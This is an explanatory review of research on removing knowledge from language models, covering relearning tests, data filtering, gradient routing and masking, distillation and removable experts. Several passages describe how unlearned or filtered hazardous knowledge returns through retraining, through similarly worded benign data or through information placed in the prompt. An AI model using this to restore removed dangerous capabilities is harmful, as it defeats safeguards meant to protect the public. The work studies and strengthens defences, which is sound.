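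The researchers also checked whether the retraining test could find knowledge that they knew was still present. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it was 98 percent accurate. They then froze those layers, which kept the knowledge in place, and applied unlearning to the second half. Accuracy fell to 35 percent on the birthdays the model was supposed to forget but was still 82 percent on those it was supposed to keep. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the forgotten birthdays to 83 percent.

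A low score on V is still weaker evidence than a high one. Deeb and Roger point out that a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that restoring some wouldn't restore the others. This happens in the linear example where the damage affects B but not A. The test also works only for separate facts. It is hard to divide the ability to write computer code, for example, into halves that reveal nothing about each other.

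### Knowledge from pretraining and from fine-tuning

The invented birthdays gave a different result from the pretrained facts. After gradient difference or training on incorrect answers, the recovery rate was below 35 percent. Since no model can score above 100 percent, accuracy on V must also have been below 35 percent, close to the 31.2 percent scored by the model that had never seen the names. These methods seem to have removed most of the birthdays, or at least hidden them from this test. RMU did not, and its recovery rate stayed high.

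The model had learned the birthdays, unlike the other facts, in a short round of fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger suspect that such training changes a model only superficially, which makes it easier to undo. They tested only one set of fine-tuned facts, but *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports a related difference in models that handle both images and text. Unlearning removed pretrained knowledge more slowly than fine-tuned knowledge, averaged over eight methods. Some of the methods either barely worked or wrecked the model, which narrowed the average gap.

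That paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect a difference between fine-tuned and pretrained knowledge. A developer could in principle remove fine-tuned knowledge by restoring the weights from before the fine-tuning, without losing any knowledge the model had then. No such earlier version exists for pretrained knowledge, and under the paper's assumptions, removing it always removes some other knowledge too.

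Researchers often test unlearning methods by fine-tuning a model on invented facts and then removing them, because they know exactly what the model was taught. These tests can make a method look more effective than it would be on knowledge from pretraining, which is usually what developers want to remove.

### Results from newer methods

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, applied the held-out test to newer methods on Llama-3.1-8B. They retrained the model on 80 percent of the removed material and tested it on the other 20 percent. The table gives their results on computer security questions, where the original model scored 57.6 percent. The recovered fractions are calculated from these scores, and the original model received no extra training. The last column gives scores on a general test, where the original model scored 65.1 percent.

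| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After retraining | Recovered fraction | General test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 90% | 52.8% |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 76% | 64.1% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 45% | 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 94% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 45% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 18% | 64.7% |

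MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of the model's blocks of neurons away from their original values. Two additions, CIR and the paper's own method, MCU, steer unlearning away from features that many texts share.

RMU and MLP Breaking did little better here than the methods tested in 2024. Right after unlearning, all six versions scored within about seven points of guessing, so a test without retraining would have shown little difference between them. After retraining, their scores ranged from 31.6 to 55.8 percent. The best combination left the model only a few points above guessing and barely lowered its score on the general test.

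MLP Breaking with CIR left the model with a score of 20.2 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Part of the later rise may therefore be a return to guessing, in which case the recovered fraction overstates how much knowledge the model regained.

Even the best combination may not remove every kind of knowledge. MCU did little without CIR, since RMU with MCU alone went back up to 53.9 percent. The results also come from only one retraining procedure, and a different one might recover more.

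### Why the knowledge returns

To find out why ordinary unlearning is so easy to reverse, Xiao, Xu and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the lists of numbers that Llama-3.1-8B's layers produce. This method finds the directions along which the lists vary most. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation, and many minor directions accounted for the rest.

Unlearning mainly changed the dominant directions. Retraining on other removed facts often reversed over 90 percent of those changes, but much less of the changes along minor directions. The researchers derived an approximate formula for the share reversed along direction k:

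Share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c σₖ² T)

Here σₖ² is the variance along the direction, T is the number of retraining steps, and c is a positive constant. If a dominant direction has 100 times the variance of a minor one, retraining that has reversed 90 percent of the change along the dominant direction will have reversed only about 2 percent along the minor one.

In the two-weight network, retraining on A repairs the part of the damage that lies along A's input, which also helps B because the two inputs point partly the same way. The geometry is similar in a language model, where different facts share the dominant directions. Retraining on some facts therefore undoes much of what unlearning did to the rest, but it does little to reverse changes outside the shared directions.

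Under this formula, the minor directions would also recover, but in the example they would take about 100 times as many steps. The researchers separately argue that these directions wouldn't recover, because different facts push the weights in conflicting ways along them and the pushes average out. Both arguments rest on a simplified, linear picture of how a network learns, so they help explain the pattern but don't guarantee that a removal will last.

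### Comparison with a model that never had the knowledge

Researchers can often train a second copy of a model without some of the fine-tuning material and use that copy as a reference. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) trained such a reference. It also removed a tenth of a data set from a model, retrained the model on a tenth of the removed part, and measured how easily the model could complete a removed answer from its opening words. The reference model stayed poor at this throughout the retraining.

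The paper compared standard updates, which adjust each weight separately, with updates that treat each table of weights as a whole. Less of the removed material came back with the whole-table updates for every unlearning method it tried. The best combination stayed close throughout to the reference model, which shows how a model without the knowledge would respond to the same retraining. This comparison is more informative than a low score alone. But there was little retraining, and the paper suggests that the larger changes made by its method may just take more fine-tuning to undo.

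For knowledge from pretraining, researchers rarely have a reference model that was trained without the material. Making one would require filtering the material out of the training data and retraining the whole model, and unlearning is meant to avoid that expense.

### Retraining on other material

Most of these experiments retrain the model on some of what it was supposed to lose. A harder question for developers is whether ordinary fine-tuning can bring knowledge back by accident. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) studies cases in which removed knowledge returns after training on text that doesn't contain it. Since that text can't supply the knowledge, the model must not have fully lost it.

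Earlier work mostly attributed the recovery to training on text about the same topic. The paper finds that topic has a limited effect and that similar sentence structure matters more. If the removed material consisted of questions such as "Where was this author born?", training on harmless questions with the same wording but a different subject might bring back some of the answers. Possibly the model had learned to give useless answers to that type of sentence but retained the facts. A developer who checks new training data only for forbidden topics could miss such questions.

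Tests that don't retrain a model can miss knowledge that remains after unlearning. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning reduced the accuracy of Yi-6B, a six-billion-parameter model, on the removed material from 78.9 percent to zero. Retraining restored lost knowledge, but none of the tested methods that avoided retraining did, including storing the weights at lower precision.

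## Training methods meant to make removal last

The held-out relearning test shows that applying unlearning to a finished model often leaves the knowledge in its weights. Developers can instead keep the material out during training, or confine it to parts of the model they can delete later. They can also train a new model on the outputs of an unlearned one.

None of these methods stops a model from learning the material afterward. Anyone with the weights and enough suitable text can teach it the subject, just as they could teach a model that had never met it. Whether a removal is durable is therefore a question of cost, which a ratio can express:

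Durability = training needed to regain the capability / training that a model without it needs to learn it

A ratio near 0 means the knowledge was only hidden, while a ratio near 1 means the model has no head start over one that never had the capability.

### Keeping the material out of pretraining

Data filtering removes unwanted text before pretraining begins. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used it to keep models from learning biology with possible uses in weapons. Their filter had two stages:

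1. A program searches every document for words from a blocklist. About 92 percent of documents contain too few of them to raise suspicion, and stay in.
2. A small language model reads the remaining documents and decides which to remove.

The second stage used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the main model. A stricter version skipped this stage and removed every document the blocklist had flagged, about 8 percent of the pretraining text.

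The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They tested the models on questions about the unwanted biology, after discarding questions that other models could answer from the options alone. This mattered because choosing the longest option gave the right answer 46 percent of the time on the original test. When the filtered models had to judge each answer separately, they did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

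The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of specialized biology text, more than ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival safeguard that scrambles a model's internal activity when the model processes unwanted material. Accidental recovery therefore seems much less likely after filtering than after unlearning.

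Also training the models on false biology documents brought no clear benefit. It often raised their scores on the biology questions, possibly because the documents still made them familiar with the subject.

Like an ablated model, a filtered one can still use information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the relevant summary was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the summary.

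The researchers point out that if a model can find the information with a search tool, the user could find it too, so the model may add little. This is less reassuring if the user needs the model to explain the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of AI safety methods, also lists online retrieval as a limit of filtering.

### Filtering single words

Removing whole documents is wasteful if only a few sentences in them are unwanted, but a model can learn a surprising amount from those sentences if they stay in. GPT-2, for example, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained a classifier to mark medical tokens. In one version, the model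 could read these tokens but didn't learn to predict them. In another, they replaced the tokens with a placeholder, so the model couldn't read them either.

The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to dividing the computing power by about 30.

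These factors make the differences in skill sound larger than they are, because predictions improve slowly as computing power grows. If each doubling of computing power lowers a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by 3 percent, then a factor of 7,000, or about 13 doublings, means the filtered model's loss would be roughly 50 percent higher. The exam results are easier to interpret. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable decline in other subjects, including biology.

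The factor of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model learned in pretraining, not how long it would take to teach the model medicine later. In a separate test, filtering was ten times as robust to retraining as a leading unlearning method.

Filtering also had a larger effect in larger models. Larger models could still need stricter filters, a common worry because they learn more from each example. The filtered models got better at predicting medical text as their size increased, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones. A large filtered model can therefore be further behind its unfiltered counterpart than a small one is, and still predict medical text better than the small one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats whether larger models need more filtering as unsettled.

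The same paper raises the question of whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from harmless text that a filter lets through. This is a serious problem where harmful and harmless capabilities overlap. For example, defending a computer network takes many of the skills needed to attack one, so a filter that removes attack skills may also damage defensive ones.

Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behavior. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without toxic text weren't consistently harder to retrain than ordinary ones. They suggest that scientific facts come from a small part of the training text, whereas being rude or complying with harmful requests doesn't require precise knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise says that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviors.

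### Sending unwanted learning to parts that can be deleted

Filters miss some of the documents they are meant to catch and flag others that are harmless. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that O'Brien's filter catches 98 percent of the documents it is meant to catch, but that only 44 percent of those it flags belong to the target. A more selective filter would keep more harmless text but miss more of the target.

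Gradient routing is an attempt to tolerate such mistakes. The model trains on everything, but the developer controls which of its weights can learn from which text. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method and applied it to language models in three steps:

1. They added extra neurons to some layers.
2. During training, they reduced or reversed what the original neurons in those layers learned from chosen words in the unwanted text, so that the extra neurons did most of the learning.
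3. They deleted the extra neurons and briefly trained the model on the remaining text to repair the damage.

The researchers first tried gradient routing on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, where the unwanted stories mentioned trees or forests. When they labeled only some of the unwanted stories, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, even after they retrained the model on 64 unwanted stories. When they labeled all of them, filtering held up best. Gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories, especially when they routed more text.

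A test on a model with 700 million parameters was less convincing. The researchers routed 20 words related to viruses and genetics to particular neurons. Deleting those neurons damaged predictions of ordinary text at least as much as predictions of the target text, although a little training repaired most of the damage. After retraining on two target documents, the loss on target text was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.03 for ordinary text. The removal was selective, but retraining on only two documents is a mild test of whether it lasts.

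### The masking rule and mislabeled text

Shilov and colleagues developed selective gradient masking, a stricter version of Cloud's method that reserves a small set of attention heads and neurons in every layer for the target subject. Cloud's method blocked the learning signal on its way through the network, which also disturbed what other weights learned. The newer version calculates the signal normally and then cancels changes to the weights that shouldn't learn. The table shows the rule for each kind of text.

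| Label on the text | Reserved weights | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Target subject | Active and learning | Active but not learning |
| Other subjects | Switched off | Active and learning |
| Uncertain | Active and learning | Active and learning |

The method in the first row keeps labeled target text from changing the main part of the model. The method in the second row trains that part to work without the reserved weights, which the developer sets to zero at the end.

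The third row shows how the method can tolerate mistakes. Some target text will always end up in the uncertain group, where every weight can learn from it. But training adjusts weights to reduce the network's error, and the reserved weights may already have removed most of that error. Suppose the right output is 1, and the network adds the contributions of one reserved weight and one ordinary weight. If the reserved weight already supplies 0.9 after training on labeled text, the remaining error is 0.1. When both weights learn equally from an unlabeled example, the ordinary weight comes to supply only 0.05, which is all that remains after the reserved weight is deleted. A model trained on filtered data has no reserved weight, so its ordinary weight would keep learning from the examples the filter missed until it supplied the full 1.

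Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. They saw a sign of it when they routed the single word "California" to one position in a model's internal list of numbers. Unrouted words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that position.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much gets past the reserved weights. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target, and deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabeled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen far less of it:

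Leakage = 965,000 tokens / 144 million unlabeled tokens ≈ 0.7%

A filter has 100 percent leakage by this definition, because an ordinary model learns fully from whatever the filter misses. The training method's leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. This is encouraging, but these models are far too small to show that the trend continues in large language models.

### How long it took to relearn biology

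In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model they trained on Wikipedia. They compared it with two models trained on filtered data. The first filter excluded articles labeled as biology, and the second also excluded articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on the unfiltered data. The last column uses the more strictly filtered model as the reference.

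| Removal method | Biology text needed to catch up | Durability |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 13 million tokens | 14% |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million tokens | 92% |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens | 100% |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million tokens | 100% |

Removal by masking therefore lasted about as long as removal by strict filtering, but the model could still learn from articles on medicine and chemistry. It was slightly worse at predicting general text, performing about as well as an ordinary model trained with 5 or 6 percent less computing power.

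A weaker model may also relearn more slowly for reasons unrelated to the removal. To check this, the researchers retrained filtered models taken from earlier in training, when they were as weak on general text as the masked model. In the later stages, the masked model relearned biology at about the same rate as the comparable model filtered for biology alone. Its small lead over that kind of filtering in the table may therefore reflect its general weakness, but its large lead over RMU probably reflects more lasting removal.

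The researchers measured only how well the model predicted text, because models this small don't give meaningful results on harder tests of dangerous knowledge. They also expect masking, like filtering, to be vulnerable to information supplied in the prompt.

### Training a new network on the old one's outputs

Filtering and masking require a developer to sort the training text before pretraining. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a method that could start from a model that already had the unwanted capability.

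They first asked whether it would be enough to make such a model behave perfectly. They trained one network with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual network to give the same outputs as the English-only one, on Korean text as well as English. They did this by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of predictions is from another:

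D = Σ p(y) log[p(y) / q(y)]

Here p(y) is the probability that the English-only network gives to the next token y, and q(y) is the probability that the network in training gives it. D is zero when p(y) and q(y) are equal for every token.

The bilingual network came close to matching the English-only network's outputs, but it relearned Korean much faster. A third network, which started from random weights and learned from the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only one. The two imitators behaved almost identically before retraining, so testing their outputs at that point would not have revealed the difference.

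This suggests a way to make unlearning last. A developer applies an ordinary unlearning method and then trains a fresh network to imitate the resulting model's outputs, a procedure called distillation. The old weights may still encode Korean, but the fresh network learns only from the outputs. If these reveal almost nothing about Korean, the fresh network has little to learn the language from.

The unlearning has to work well in the model's behavior before distillation, though. In a second experiment, the researchers tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. One unlearning method left the model with only 62 percent accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8 percent on multiplication and division. The removal was less durable after distilling that model than after distilling one with a cleaner separation between the two sets of skills.

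Training a fresh network costs almost as much as pretraining, so Lee and colleagues also tried resetting the old one only partly. They changed every weight as follows:

New weight = (1 − α) × old weight + αβ × random number

The setting α controls how much of each weight disappears, and β controls how much noise replaces it. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, for example, each weight shrinks to 40 percent of its old value and gains a little noise. The damaged network then learns from the unlearned model's outputs until it regains at least 95 percent of that model's performance on the material to be kept. Larger values of α made the removal more durable but required more training to repair the damage.

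In retraining tests of up to 500 steps, the method at its strongest setting removed capabilities as durably as filtering the data with perfect labels. It used 60 to 80 percent of the computing power needed to retrain from scratch and required labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data.

The results were weaker on a larger model, Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma-2-2B, from which the researchers tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks. The method slowed relearning, but the model scored 4.88 percent lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers blame the short repair phase, which used only 0.015 percent as much text as the original pretraining. That is plausible, but they have not shown that more training would solve the problem at this size.

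The method may be most useful to companies that already distill large models into cheaper ones. If they unlearn the unwanted material first, distillation makes the removal harder to reverse.

### Experts that can be left out

Deleting an expert from an ordinary mixture-of-experts model has unpredictable effects, because all the experts were trained together on mixed text. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained each expert separately so that organizations could contribute private data to a shared model and withdraw it later.

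The researchers began with a public model with seven billion parameters. For each private data set, they copied the model's blocks of neurons and trained the copy as a new expert alongside the original. They froze the original blocks and the attention layers so the private data couldn't change them. Each expert also learned its own entry for the router. They then combined the public model and seven experts into a model with 37 billion parameters.

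Removing an expert therefore removes everything the model learned from that expert's private data. To get it back, someone would need to train a new expert, and Shi and colleagues used 50 billion tokens to train each of theirs. But this guarantee doesn't extend to the capability itself, which may remain in the public model or the other experts.

The table shows why that matters. The middle columns give scores for copies of the public model, each of which the researchers trained further on a single data set. "Best unrelated copy" is the highest score among copies trained on a different kind of text.

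| Task | Public model alone | Copy trained on matching text | Best unrelated copy | Combined model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 13.6 | 48.5 |
| Computer code | 1.1 | 21.0 | 15.8 | 17.2 |
| Writing poems | 47.8 | 67.5 | 51.8 | 62.2 |
| Writing news | 76.0 | 77.7 | 57.6 | 80.7 |

Leaving out the mathematics expert would probably remove most of the model's mathematical ability, since no other part supplies nearly as much of it. The model could still write news without the news expert, because the public model already has that ability. When the researchers left out the news expert, the score for news fell but the other scores hardly changed. They had used a classifier to remove news articles from the public data, so the remaining skill must come from articles the classifier missed or from a general ability to write.

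The public model can barely program, but the copy trained on mathematics scored 15.8 on code, almost as much as the combined model. Leaving out the code expert while keeping the mathematics expert might therefore remove little coding ability. A developer would have to test every combination of experts to know how well each can program.

Separate experts are also sensitive to mislabeled text. Cloud and colleagues tried an earlier design in which one expert handled the unwanted stories and another handled the rest. Unless every unwanted story had a label, deleting the first expert removed nothing. Only the second expert had learned from the unlabeled stories, so the first could not absorb them.

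*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) combines removable parts with gradient routing. Each layer has a large core and several small modules, and the label on each piece of training text determines which module learns from it. The core and modules work together, which should allow absorption. A developer can switch modules on or off for different users. The paper reports that a single such model approximates five models trained separately on filtered data.

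Moving knowledge into a removable part is much harder after pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) added new experts to an existing mixture-of-experts model and tried to shift hazardous biology knowledge into them. Gradient masking can keep new knowledge out of the original experts but doesn't remove what they already hold, and with masking alone, the measure of target knowledge left in the original parts was 68.4 percent. The full method, which also tried to remove the knowledge from the original experts, lowered it only to 64.3 percent.

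### The price of teaching it again

Even a removal with a durability of 100 percent may take little training to reverse if the capability took little training to learn. In the Wikipedia experiment, biology made up 3.7 percent of 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. The strictly filtered model caught up after 92 million tokens, about two-thirds as many. It had not been trained on biology, but it had already learned English and much else that helps in learning biology from text. The training needed to reverse a removal should therefore be compared with what a capable model needs to learn one more subject, which is less than the subject took during pretraining.

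O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps of retraining isn't much in absolute terms. Someone who can run 100 steps has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training text may be the greater obstacle. Their retraining text came from a research project whose data sets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and it was a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous material, which should be harder to collect because it takes rarer expertise. But they say nobody yet understands how the effort spent collecting such text relates to what a model can learn from it.
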